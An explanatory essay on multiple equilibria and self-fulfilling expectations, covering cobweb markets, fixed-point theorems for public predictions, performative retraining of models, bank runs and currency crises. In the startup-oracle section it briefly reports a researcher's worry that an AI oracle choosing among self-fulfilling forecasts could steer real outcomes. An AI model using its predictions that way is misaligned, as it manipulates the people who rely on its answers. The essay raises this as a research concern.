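# Multiple equilibria, sunspots and learnability in models where expectations shape outcomes

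## How expectations enter the outcomes they concern

Many economic and social outcomes depend partly on what people expect them to be. The price of a crop depends on how much farmers planted, and farmers plant according to the price they expect at harvest. A currency falls faster when its holders expect it to fall, because they hurry to sell it. Thomas Sargent gives both examples in an Econlib article. A forecast of rain does not change the chance of rain, but a gloomy outlook from the president of the European Central Bank may itself make a recession more likely, as Hommes (2013) remarks in *Reflexivity, Expectations Feedback and Almost Self-fulfilling Equilibria*.

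Economists call a model self-referential when its outcomes depend on expectations about those same outcomes. A forecast in such a model helps cause the outcome it predicts, so several different forecasts may each come true if everyone believes them. Since the 1960s economists have studied when this happens and which of these forecasts people could plausibly arrive at. Having several possible outcomes also makes it harder to prove that such a system will behave well, because whoever writes the proof has to specify which outcome it covers.

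### A farmer's forecast

Take a crop that needs a season to grow and that nobody can store. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, built his theory on this market. Suppose buyers will take 12 − 2p tonnes when the price is p, and suppose farmers together grow as many tonnes as the price they expect (expect 8, grow 8). The price then settles where 12 − 2p equals the expected price, which rearranges to

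price = 6 − 0.5 × expected price.

If farmers expect a price of 8, they grow a lot and the price falls to 2. If they expect 2, they grow little and the price rises to 5. If they expect 4, the price is 4.

This is one case of the linear model behind most of the theory:

outcome = a + b × expected outcome.

Here a represents everything other than expectations that affects the outcome, and b measures how strongly, and in which direction, expectations affect it. In Muth's market, b is negative, and its size is how much supply responds to the expected price divided by how much demand responds to the actual price. In the example above, b is −1/2.

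If a = 2 and b = 0.5, a forecast x comes true when x = 2 + 0.5x, so 0.5x = 2 and x = 4. In the farm market, b is negative and the forecast comes true when x = 6 − 0.5x, so 1.5x = 6 and x is again 4. In general, the self-confirming forecast is a/(1 − b), provided b is not 1. When b = 1, every forecast comes true if a is zero, and none does otherwise.

Both examples have the same answer, 4, but behave differently when people expect something else. With b = 0.5, people who expect 8 get 6, which is lower than they expected but still above 4. This is positive feedback, because higher expectations lead to higher outcomes. With b = −0.5, people who expect 8 get 2, because the feedback is negative and higher expectations lead to lower outcomes. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, give commodity markets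 as the standard negative case. Asset markets are the standard positive case, since an investor who expects a share's price to be higher next month will pay more for it today.

The importance of this is easiest to see when b is close to 1. Hommes describes two artificial markets that share the self-confirming price of 60 and have feedback coefficients of −20/21 and +20/21. If everyone forecasts 80, the price in the negative market is about 41, and the forecasters know at once that something is wrong. In the positive market the price is about 79, so the forecast misses by less than 1 even though it is 20 above the equilibrium. Hommes calls such situations almost self-fulfilling. They show that people can forecast accurately without being near an equilibrium.

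### The feedback map and its fixed points

The relation need not be a straight line. The feedback map g is the function that takes a believed forecast and returns the outcome it brings about. A fixed point of g is a value x with g(x) = x, a forecast that comes true when people believe it.

The standard 45-degree diagram shows where the fixed points are and what happens near them. It plots g with the believed forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. A line rising from the origin at 45 degrees marks where forecast and outcome are equal, and the fixed points are where g meets that line.

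The diagram also shows what happens if people forecast repeatedly in the crudest way, by expecting this year whatever happened last year. Start at some forecast on the horizontal axis and move vertically to g, which gives the outcome. Move sideways to the 45-degree line, which turns the outcome into the next forecast. Then go vertically to g again, and so on. For g(x) = 2 + 0.5x, starting from 8, the values run 8, 6, 5, 4.5, a staircase coming down to 4. In the farm market they run 8, 2, 5, 3.5, 4.25, and the path winds around the crossing in a shrinking square spiral. (Economists call this the cobweb model, after the look of that picture.)

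In both cases each round multiplies the distance from 4 by b, so the distance shrinks if b is between −1 and 1 and grows if b is outside that range. A fixed point is locally stable under repeated forecasting if all starting forecasts close enough to it lead back to it. For a curved g, the same test applies to the slope at the fixed point, which is locally stable if g is less steep there than the 45-degree line, whether g slopes up or down.

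Curvature also allows a map to have several separate fixed points. *Dynamics in One Dimension*, one of QuantEcon's open lectures on computational economics, uses g(x) = x², which meets the 45-degree line at 0 and at 1. Its slope is 0 at the first point and 2 at the second. Applying g repeatedly from 0.9 leads down to 0, while starting from 1.1 leads to infinity. Although 1 is a fixed point, iteration never reaches it from a start even slightly to either side.

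Whether a market settles at its fixed point also depends on how people revise their forecasts. QuantEcon's *The Cobweb Model* simulates a soybean market in which supply rises steeply over a middle range of expected prices and flattens out on either side. With the lecture's parameters, the fixed point is near 6.37 and the slope of g there is about −1.2. If farmers always expect last year's price, this slope is slightly too steep for the market to settle, and prices cycle indefinitely. If they instead move their forecast three quarters of the way from the old forecast towards the latest price, each round multiplies a small forecast error by 0.25 + 0.75 × (−1.2), or about −0.65, and the market settles at the same fixed point. Stability therefore depends on both the map and the forecasting rule, so a claim that an equilibrium "is stable" is incomplete until it names the rule. When forecasts adjust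 in small enough steps, a steep negative slope doesn't prevent convergence, and only a slope of 1 or more does. This is the basic idea behind the condition called expectational stability, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives for a single feedback coefficient as a value below 1.

### Rational expectations

Farmers who expect last year's price in a market that keeps swinging make the same mistake every year. Muth thought this implausible. He hypothesised that firms' expectations, given their information, centre on what the relevant economic theory predicts. In the modern version, which Woodford (2013) states in *Macroeconomic Analysis Without the Rational Expectations Hypothesis*, the probabilities people believe in coincide with those the model generates. A state in which this holds is a rational expectations equilibrium.

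The hypothesis is weaker than it sounds in one way. It leaves room for error. If unpredictable weather moves the harvest, farmers who expect 4 will see prices scattered around 4, and all the hypothesis rules out is a pattern in their mistakes that they could have used. Muth also did not suppose that farmers solve equations, or that they all agree. Individual errors wash out in the total so long as they are not strongly correlated across firms. (Hommes doubts precisely this condition, since under positive feedback people's errors may well line up.)

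The hypothesis is also much stronger than it sounds because it describes a whole population, not a single forecaster. Evans and McGough (2020), in *Adaptive Learning in Macroeconomics*, point out that it is not in general rational to hold rational expectations unless everyone else holds them. In the farm market, if every farmer but one expects last year's price of 8, the price will be 2. The remaining farmer is too small to affect the price, so that farmer's best forecast is 2. The equilibrium forecast of 4, which economists call rational, would be wrong. In the positive-feedback example, the lone forecaster should predict 6, halfway between the equilibrium value and everyone else's mistaken forecast.

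This somewhat weakens Muth's own defence of the idea. He argued that if the theory predicted better than firms did, an insider could profit by speculating, running a firm or selling forecasts, and that such profits would vanish only once firms' expectations matched the theory. The profit motive does give farmers a reason to stop expecting 8. But it rewards them for forecasting what will actually happen given what the others are doing, and this year that is 2. Whether people who each pursue that reward end up at 4 has to be worked out separately.

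People may also be unable to form rational expectations. In *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, Moll (2025) uses the example of a household considering a mortgage. In models where people differ in wealth, future interest rates depend on how assets are distributed across the economy, so a household with rational expectations has to forecast that whole distribution. The resulting equations are hard to solve even with the best numerical methods, and Moll concludes that economists should stop assuming that households make this calculation. Woodford is more inclined to treat rational expectations as a useful benchmark, but considers them a strong assumption just after a new policy begins, when nobody has experience of it. He groups the weaker alternatives by whether people are assumed to reach sensible beliefs by reasoning from an understanding of the economy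 or by finding patterns in what they have observed.

The assumption has lasted partly because of the Lucas critique. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that equations fitted to past data reflect decisions people made while expecting the old policy, so changing the policy also changes the equations. Economists therefore can't predict a new policy's effects by simulating it with the old equations, however well those equations have forecast so far.

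### When today depends on tomorrow

In the farm market people forecast a price, and then that price arrives. Many models have a different timing, in which today's value depends on the value people expect for tomorrow:

today's value = a + b × value expected for tomorrow.

Suppose, for example, that a share pays a dividend of 3 a year and the interest rate is 5%. Investors will pay the discounted value of the dividend plus the price they expect next year, so today's price is (expected price next year + 3)/1.05. A constant price of 60 satisfies this, since 63/1.05 = 60.

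Many other price paths are also consistent with correct expectations. A price of 61 today is right if investors expect 61.05 next year. That expectation is right if they then expect about 61.10 for the year after, and so on. The gap above 60 grows by 5% a year, so after a century the share costs more than 190, though the dividend is still 3. Investors on this path never make a forecasting error. Every other starting price has a path with the same property, although paths that start below 60 eventually reach negative prices.

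The equation lacks a starting condition. In a model of a country's capital stock, the machines left from last year provide one, but a share price can jump to any level this morning if expectations jump with it. There is also no final day from which to reason backwards. Economists usually supply the missing condition by requiring the path to stay bounded, which in this example leaves only 60. Muth was already doing this in 1961. When he let speculators store the crop, today's price came to depend on tomorrow's expected price. The solution then had one shrinking and one exploding component, and he set the exploding one to zero.

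Requiring paths to be bounded does not always leave a single solution. Solving forward divides the gap by b at each step, whereas repeated forecasting multiplied it by b, so the paths above explode only because b is less than 1. If a = −4 and b = 2, the constant solution is again 4, but a path starting at 8 now goes to 6, 5, 4.5 and so on, and one starting at 0 goes to 2, 3, 3.5 and so on. All of these paths are bounded and people forecast correctly on all of them, so requiring boundedness excludes none of them.

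### Existence, number and occurrence

People often confuse three questions: whether an equilibrium exists, how many there are, and which one will occur. A straight-line map with b different from 1 has exactly one equilibrium, which may be why the third question is easy to overlook. For curved maps, fixed-point theorems establish existence under fairly mild conditions, but they generally don't determine how many equilibria there are or which one will occur.

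Okano (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection and Closure in DSGE Solution Methods*, examines routine work with DSGE models, the standard macroeconomic models in which households and firms look ahead. He separates the model's equations, the operator through which expectations feed back into outcomes, and the rule that selects one path from all those the operator leaves unchanged. Software for these models often reports a "unique stable solution". On Okano's account, this means that only one path passed the selection rule, which typically requires paths to stay bounded. The exploding paths also satisfied the feedback equation, but the economist excluded them by choosing that rule.

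There may be good grounds for the exclusion, since a share price that climbs for ever on a dividend of 3 is implausible. But those grounds must come from outside the feedback map, from what people initially believed or how they revise their beliefs. For example, 0 and 1 are both fixed points of g(x) = x², and only the starting forecast and the forecasting rule distinguish them.

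## What fixed-point theorems prove about public predictions

Social scientists argued about whether a published forecast could be right at all, except by luck, before they asked which of several self-confirming forecasts would occur. Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, thought it couldn't. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the argument to his 1928 habilitation thesis. He argued that when an economic forecast is published with enough authority, people act on it and change the outcome, making the forecast wrong. Correcting the forecast doesn't obviously help, because people react to the corrected version too. The philosopher Karl Popper had similar doubts, and called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the Oedipus effect.

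The sociologist Robert Merton was more interested in forecasts that start out false and come true because people believe them, and he left forecasts that defeat themselves to a footnote. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton 1948) describes an invented bank that was sound until a rumour of insolvency led depositors to withdraw their money, which ruined it. By contrast, Merton noted, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Merton required the belief to be false at the start. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs 2011) also includes arbitrary beliefs, where a different belief would have created a different reality. This broader definition better fits a feedback map with several fixed points, since none of them is the true value until people believe it.

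A self-fulfilling forecast can still be inaccurate. Patomäki's *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy* gives the example of a central bank that forecasts higher inflation. Workers respond by asking for higher wages, and firms raise prices. This makes inflation more likely to rise, as the bank forecast, but it may also push inflation past the bank's exact figure. Morgenstern's challenge is hardest to meet for exact forecasts of this kind.

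Two replies appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections, where a published forecast may draw voters to the leader (the bandwagon effect) or to the candidate who is behind (the underdog effect). Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which change nothing because nobody hears them, and asked when a forecaster could allow for the effect of a public prediction and still be right. Both papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that this is possible if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast.

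### The proof for one variable

Let x be the share of the vote that a forecaster announces for a candidate, and g(x) the share the candidate then wins. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the graph of g fits inside a square whose diagonal is the 45-degree line. At the left edge, x = 0 and g(x) can't be lower than 0, so the graph starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge, x = 1 and g(x) can't be higher than 1, so the graph ends on or below it. If g is continuous, its graph must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point g(x) = x. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this by inviting the reader to try joining the two edges with a pencil that stays inside the square, which can't be done without touching the diagonal or lifting the pencil.

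Suppose that, with an underdog effect, a candidate's vote share is g(x) = 0.77 − 0.4x when the forecaster announces x. The candidate gets 53% if the forecaster announces 60%, and 55.8% if the forecaster announces 53%. If the forecaster announces 55%, the candidate gets exactly that share.

The forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem solves g(x) = x first and publishes once. In this example, repeated correction would also have led to 55%. In the soybean market of the previous section, it would never settle, but a forecast of 6.37 would still come true if every farmer believed it. The philosopher Roger Buck took the theorem to be about repeated correction and argued that correct public prediction is possible provided the series of corrected forecasts converges. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood the theorem.

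### Continuity, boundedness and belief

If the outcome does not vary continuously with the forecast, there may be no correct forecast to publish. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The graph of outcome against forecast jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/2, so it never meets the diagonal, where the two are equal. A forecaster who keeps revising the forecast to match the last outcome will alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

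Such jumps are common where people act on a forecast by comparing it with a cutoff. Schools often give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below some level, and Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence from Wisconsin that the actual chance of graduating jumps at that level. The direction of the jump matters. Only a downward jump can carry the graph from above the diagonal to below it without touching, and help that stops once the forecast is high enough produces a downward jump. (Votes come in whole numbers, so strictly speaking no election has a continuous g. This does little harm by itself. If no step is bigger than one vote, some forecast will be right to within one vote.)

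Shares and probabilities are bounded, but prices and inflation rates aren't. If firms and unions always add a point to whatever inflation rate the central bank announces, then g(x) = x + 1, which is continuous but never meets the diagonal, so no announcement is correct. Imposing a ceiling makes the theorem apply again, but it may not help the forecaster. If inflation could never exceed 50%, the only correct forecast would be 50%.

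The forecaster also has to know g, including how far people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, considers this so demanding that forecasters may never discover the correct forecast even where one exists. Every degree of belief gives a different g, with its own fixed points. He imagines a population of "trackers", people who do what they expect others to do. If they fully believe a forecast of what share of people will cooperate, it comes true whatever the number. If the forecaster instead announces 7/8 and knows that the result will be only half of that, he can correctly predict 7/16 in private, but the published forecast is wrong. If the result were always half the announcement, the only correct public forecast would be zero.

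His "hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid the road they think will be busy. If there are enough of them, and people correct their expectations only part of the way after each mistake, behaviour settles at a level that depends on incentives and not on the forecast. A forecaster who knows the incentives can publish that level without knowing how many people will believe it, though it may take time to come true. So Morgenstern's difficulty is less serious under negative feedback than it first appears, but under strong positive feedback the forecaster must also predict how many people will believe the forecast.

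Jordan (1980), in *On the Predictability of Economic Events*, studied a harder problem than the 1954 papers, in which people trade under uncertainty and the forecaster's published prediction is based on data and must be statistically correct. He found that a correct prediction may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even in otherwise well-behaved economies. The 1954 result therefore holds when the prediction is a single number and the response to it is continuous and known, but it doesn't show that social events in general are publicly predictable.

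### Brouwer, Banach and Tarski

Brouwer's theorem also covers forecasts of many variables at once. Two other theorems each replace its continuity condition with a different one and give more information about the fixed points.

| Theorem | Condition on g | Fixed points | Repeated forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brouwer | continuous, from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself | at least one | may never settle |
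| Banach | shrinks the distance between any two forecasts by at least a fixed proportion | exactly one | converges from every start |
| Tarski | increasing, from a closed interval to itself | a least and a greatest, possibly the same | climbs from the bottom to the least, and falls from the top to the greatest, if g is also continuous |

Mathematicians call a map that meets Banach's condition a contraction. It can't have two fixed points, because g would leave both in place instead of bringing them closer together. The farm market with b = −0.5 is a contraction, since each round halves the distance to 4. The positive-feedback market with coefficient 20/21 and equilibrium price 60 is barely one. People who start at 80 and always expect the last price need 62 rounds to get within 1 of the equilibrium. Banach's theorem guarantees that they converge to it, but convergence is slower the closer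 the coefficient is to 1.

Tarski's theorem allows g to jump, provided it is increasing. An increasing function can jump only upwards, and as the Wisconsin case illustrated, only a downward jump can take a function from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it. If forecasting starts from the lowest possible forecast and each outcome becomes the next forecast, the first outcome can't be lower than the first forecast, and because g is increasing, each later outcome is at least as high as the one before. The sequence also can't pass any fixed point. The theorem extends to several variables if raising any forecast never lowers any outcome.

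None of the three says how many fixed points a continuous g has when it isn't a contraction, but in one dimension the number is usually odd. Suppose that g(0) is above 0 and g(1) is below 1, so that the graph starts strictly above the diagonal and ends strictly below it. Each crossing takes it from one side to the other, and an even number of crossings would bring it back to the side where it began. The exception is a graph that touches the diagonal without crossing, and there the slope of g is exactly 1. That is a coincidence which almost any small change in g removes, either by lifting the graph clear of the diagonal or by turning the single contact into two crossings. (The map x² has two fixed points between 0 and 1, but they sit at the two ends of the interval, which the argument excludes.)

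The crossings also alternate in direction. The graph goes from above the diagonal to below it at the first crossing, so its slope there is less than 1. It crosses back above the diagonal at the next, where its slope is greater than 1. In an economy with three such equilibria, repeated forecasting therefore leads away from the middle one.

### A startup with three self-fulfilling forecasts

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, works through such a case. His subject is oracles, AI systems designed only to answer questions. A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money arrives and how hard everyone works. If the oracle announces a probability p, the actual probability of success becomes

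g(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(αp + β), with α = −25/12 and β = −25/36.

In the formula for g, everything after the first p is the difference between outcome and forecast once the forecast is announced. This difference is zero at 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so these three forecasts come true. (The last bracket is zero only at −1/3, which isn't a probability.) Between 0 and 1, g increases throughout, from 0.05 to 0.95. Its slope is about 0.49 at 0.1, 1.17 at 0.8 and 0.79 at 0.9. Because the slope at 0.8 is greater than 1, g is not a contraction and Banach's theorem doesn't apply. Tarski's theorem does apply, because g is increasing, and the least and greatest fixed points are 0.1 and 0.9.

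Suppose the oracle first announces 0.4, which in Heitzig's example is the chance of success if it gives no answer. The announcement discourages people, and the chance falls to about 0.31. Announcing 0.31 lowers it to 0.23, and further corrections give 0.17, 0.14 and 0.12, approaching 0.1. If the oracle started at 0.85, its forecasts would rise towards 0.9 instead. The fixed point at 0.8 separates the starting forecasts that lead down to 0.1 from those that lead up to 0.9. These two sets are called basins of attraction. Forecasts near 0.8 are almost self-fulfilling. Announcing 0.79 produces a chance of about 0.788, but repeated correction from there still leads to 0.1.

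Accuracy also does not determine which answer the oracle should give. If an event has probability p and the forecast is p, the average squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at 0.8 and 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9. If 0.1 and 0.9 are a startup's possible chances of success, an oracle scored on its errors would have no reason to prefer the forecast under which the startup probably succeeds to the one under which it probably fails. Heitzig worries that any rule for choosing between answers would give a capable system a way to steer events, and proposes that the oracle report a set of values instead of one.

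### Retraining a model on data it has influenced

A bank that uses a statistical model to set interest rates has the same problem in a more complicated form. If the model rates a customer as risky, the bank charges more, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues call such predictions performative. The bank in effect announces a whole model, described by parameters θ, and deploying it produces a distribution of data, D(θ), on customers' characteristics and behaviour. Developers usually respond to changed data by retraining, which means fitting a new model to the data that arrived under the old one. Retraining is therefore a feedback map from models to models. A model is performatively stable if it is a fixed point of this map, meaning it is optimal on the data its own deployment produces.

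The simplest example from Perdomo and colleagues reduces to the straight-line map of the previous section. People come in two types, X = 1 and X = −1. The model predicts that an event happens with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X, where ε measures the influence of the prediction. The best fit to the resulting data is μ + εθ, so each retraining applies the map θ → μ + εθ, whose fixed point is μ/(1 − ε). With μ = ε = 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25.

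A stable model is not necessarily the best one to deploy. In this example, the model with the lowest average error on the data it gives rise to has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. It exaggerates the difference between the two types, which pushes their behaviour further apart and makes it easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected under a stable model never contradict it.

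The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues gives a condition under which retraining is a contraction. It uses three numbers:

- the sensitivity ε, a limit on how far the data distribution moves when the parameters move by one unit (they measure the distance between distributions by how much probability has to shift, and how far, to turn one into the other);
- the smoothness β, a limit on how fast the slope of the loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, changes as the data or the parameters change;
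- the strong convexity γ, the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum.

Suppose two models differ by a distance d. Their data differ by at most εd, so at any given parameters the slopes of their average losses differ by at most βεd. Since the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, the two minima are at most βεd/γ apart. Retraining thus multiplies the distance between models by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is below 1, Banach's theorem guarantees that there is exactly one stable model and that retraining converges to it from any start.

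Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the three conditions is dropped. The need for strong convexity is surprising, because ordinary training can do without it. Let θ lie between −1 and 1, let the outcome y always equal εθ for some positive ε, and let the loss be yθ, which is a straight line in θ. If θ starts even slightly above 0, y is positive, and retraining on that y moves θ to −1. This makes y negative, so the next retraining moves θ to 1. Retraining then alternates between −1 and 1 however small ε is, although θ = 0 is stable. These failures are worst cases, and a particular system may well settle with a ratio above 1, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

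Weaker conditions are enough to guarantee that a stable model exists. Perdomo and colleagues prove that there is at least one if the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set, the loss is convex and continuous, and the sensitivity is finite. Like Brouwer's theorem, this result gives no method of finding one, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the search can be as hard as finding Brouwer fixed points in general once the ratio is slightly above 1.

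Farina and Perdomo avoid this, and the problem of jumps, by letting the developer choose at random among several models. They use "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If the developer picks at random among the models produced by such an algorithm, the mixture is stable up to an error that shrinks as the algorithm runs, however people respond. In the earlier example with no correct forecast, if the developer announces 0.49 and 0.50 equally often, the outcomes are 1 and 0 respectively, and the average squared error is about 0.255. No single forecast could have had an average squared error below 0.25 on those outcomes, so the mixture is very nearly stable.

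This approach can require many deployments, but a large platform may be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives a method that produces a mixture of models, and the number of deployments it needs grows roughly with the number of parameters times the logarithm of the accuracy required. When the ratio εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture also yields a single stable model.

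Randomising also provides a method for finding predictions that match outcomes, which the 1954 papers lacked. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster who randomises can always efficiently find predictions that match outcomes on average, even if the response to predictions has jumps and the forecaster doesn't know it in advance. This holds when predictions affect only the outcomes and not the characteristics on which the forecaster bases them. But he also shows that such predictions can be as inaccurate as any available. Suppose that announcing a probability of 1/2 turns an event into a coin toss, while announcing 1 makes it certain. Both forecasts match outcomes on average, but the first has an average squared error of 0.25 and the second has none. A forecaster who has settled on 1/2 will see no reason in the data to change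 it.

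## Bank runs and currency crises as self-fulfilling outcomes

Merton's fictional bank failed because its depositors believed a rumour. He did not explain why a sound bank is so fragile, or why banks keep offering accounts that expose them to runs. Diamond and Dybvig (1983) answered both questions with one model in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*. Its feedback map gives the number of people who withdraw as a function of the number depositors expect to withdraw.

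### A bank with 100 depositors

Diamond (2007) works through the model with numbers in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*. A hundred people each have 1 unit to invest. Each unit is worth 2 after two periods, but only 1 if cashed in after one. Twenty-five of the hundred people will need their money after one period. Nobody knows in advance who will need it early, and those who do can't prove it.

Someone who invests alone gets 1 if they need the money early and 2 if they don't. People who dislike risk would accept less than 2 later in exchange for more than 1 early, and a bank makes that trade possible. It takes all 100 deposits and promises 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If 25 people do, the bank has to cash in 32 of its 100 units. The other 68 grow to 136, which gives the remaining 75 depositors about 1.81 each.

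Those 75 could also withdraw early and keep the cash. If a fraction f of all depositors withdraws early, each depositor who waits gets 2(1 − 1.28f)/(1 − f), so whether waiting is better depends on f.

| Early withdrawals | Payment for waiting | Better choice for someone who can wait |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.81 | wait |
| 40 | 1.63 | wait |
| 56 | 1.29 | wait |
| 57 | 1.26 | withdraw |
| 70 | 0.69 | withdraw |
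| 79 or more | 0 | withdraw |

Waiting and withdrawing both pay 1.28 when 56.25% of depositors withdraw. If depositors expect fewer withdrawals than that, only the 25 who need money withdraw, and if they expect more, everyone does. The feedback map is therefore flat at 25 below the threshold and flat at 100 above it, and both values are fixed points. In the full run, the bank pays people in the order they arrive, and its 100 units are enough for 78 of them. The average depositor gets 1, the same as anyone could have had for certain without a bank.

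Both fixed points are locally stable, since a forecast of 27 withdrawals leads back to 25 and a forecast of 97 leads to 100. Diamond infers that a run on a trusted bank needs a trigger that nearly everyone sees and believes others have seen. A newspaper story can be enough even if many readers know it is false, because they may expect other readers to act on it.

The bank could rule out runs by promising only 1 for early withdrawal, but then it would do nothing for people that they couldn't do for themselves. In this model, promising more than 1 makes the bank useful but also exposes it to runs. Diamond and Dybvig argue that people will still deposit at least some of their money if they think a run is unlikely enough, but they do not say what determines how likely it is.

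### Suspending payments and insuring deposits

Suppose the bank announces that it will pay only the first 25 people who ask for early withdrawal. Anyone who waits is now certain to get 1.81, however long the queue, so nobody who can wait has a reason to join it. The run is no longer an equilibrium, and the bank never has to turn anyone away. Any limit from 25 to 56 also prevents the run.

Limiting the number of withdrawals works perfectly only if the bank knows how many people will need their money. If that number is usually 25 but turns out to be 65, a bank that stops paying after 56 withdrawals leaves nine people in need with nothing. A higher limit would make runs possible again. Diamond and Dybvig prove that when the number is random, no contract that pays people according to their place in the queue can share risk as well as possible, because the bank has to pay the people at the front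 before it knows how long the queue is.

A government can do better, because it can tax people after they have withdrawn. If all 100 depositors took out 1.28, they would claim 128 from a bank worth 100. A tax of 0.28 on each would cover the gap and leave them with 1 after tax. It would also save enough of the bank's investments to pay 2 to anyone who had waited. Waiting is then better whatever other people do, so there is no run and the government doesn't have to collect the tax. A private insurer would need large reserves to make the same promise believable.

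In the simplest version of the model, deposit insurance therefore removes the bad equilibrium without drawbacks, provided that people believe the promise. But when the number of early withdrawals is random, the government sometimes has to collect taxes, which may distort what people do. Chicago Booth's *Bank Runs Aren't Madness* explains that insurance can also lead a bank to take excessive risks if it knows that a risky investment won't start a run. Diamond and Dybvig left risky loans out of their model but expected that insurance would have to come with regulation.

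Emergency lending by a central bank can play the same part as insurance, with the difference that a central bank can usually choose not to lend. Depositors who doubt that it will lend may run for that reason, as Diamond and Dybvig think they did in the 1930s. (The European Central Bank's 2012 promise to buy government bonds applied a similar idea to the debts of states.)

### Defending a currency peg

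A government that pegs its currency promises to keep the exchange rate fixed, but it can abandon the peg if keeping it becomes too painful. Obstfeld (1995), in *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features*, showed how expectations can cause that pain. In his main example, workers who expect a devaluation also expect imports to cost more, so they ask for higher wages in advance. If the government then keeps the peg, firms paying those wages can't compete with foreign ones, and unemployment rises. The expectation of a devaluation therefore makes devaluing more attractive to the government.

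Suppose the government values the peg at 10. Keeping it costs u if nobody expects a devaluation and u + 6 if everybody does, where u is higher when the economy is weaker. If u is below 4, the government keeps the peg whatever people expect. If u is above 10, it gives up the peg whatever they expect. Between 4 and 10, it does what people expect it to do.

These three zones recur throughout the later literature. In *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, Morris and Shin (1998) credit Obstfeld with emphasising them and call them stable, unstable and ripe for attack. They also point out that the zones don't explain why attacks came when they did. By most accounts, the European currencies attacked in the early 1990s had been ripe for at least two years, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its crisis, and the model has two equilibria throughout that time.

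### How small private errors leave one equilibrium

Morris and Shin traced the multiple equilibria to an assumption about information. In earlier models, all speculators know the state of the economy exactly, and all know that the others know it. Morris and Shin instead gave each speculator a slightly different estimate of it. Carlsson and van Damme had introduced games of this kind, called global games, for two players in 1993.

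In a simplified version of the argument, let θ be the share of speculators who must sell the currency to break the peg. If θ is zero or less, the peg falls even if no one sells, and if θ is above 1, it survives even if everyone sells. Selling costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the peg falls. Each speculator sees θ with a private error that is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.01 and 0.01, and has no other information about θ.

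The argument starts with the speculators who see the worst signals. One who sees −0.02 knows that the peg is doomed and sells. One who sees 0 thinks there is a 50% chance that it is doomed. Selling then has an expected payoff of at least 0.5 and costs 0.4, so this speculator also sells, whatever the others do. The same is true for signals up to 0.002, where the chance falls to 40%.

The other speculators can work this out. If everyone with a signal below 0.002 sells, the peg also falls at values of θ slightly above zero, up to about 0.012. Selling is then profitable on any signal up to about 0.014. These additional sales bring down the peg at still higher values of θ, and the same reasoning repeats.

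A similar argument starts with the highest signals and works down. A speculator who sees 1.02 knows that the peg can't fall and doesn't sell. Those with slightly lower signals can count on such speculators not to sell, which makes selling unattractive for them too.

The two chains of reasoning lead to a single cutoff signal, x*, and a corresponding strength of the peg, θ*. A speculator who sees x* is indifferent about selling, so for her the chance that θ is below θ* must be 40%. At θ* the peg only just falls, so the share of speculators with signals below x* must be exactly θ*. Because the errors are uniform, this 40% chance equals the share of speculators with signals above x* when the peg's strength is θ*, which is 1 − θ*. Hence 1 − θ* = 0.4, and θ* = 0.6. The peg falls if θ is 0.6 or less and survives if θ is higher.

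The threshold doesn't depend on the size of the errors, provided they aren't exactly zero. Reducing the maximum error to 0.001 gives the same threshold, but removing errors entirely brings back both equilibria everywhere between 0 and 1. This is because even tiny errors prevent common knowledge, which requires that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If θ is 0.3, every speculator can tell that the peg isn't certain to fail. But each further "everyone knows" has to allow for another pair of errors, and at the original error size, a speculator whose signal is 0.3 can no longer be sure after 15 steps.

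An attack at θ = 0.3 is still self-fulfilling, since the peg would have survived if nobody had sold. It is also predictable, because θ determines what speculators believe about each other, so we can calculate the effects of a policy. For example, a tax that raises the cost of selling from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5.

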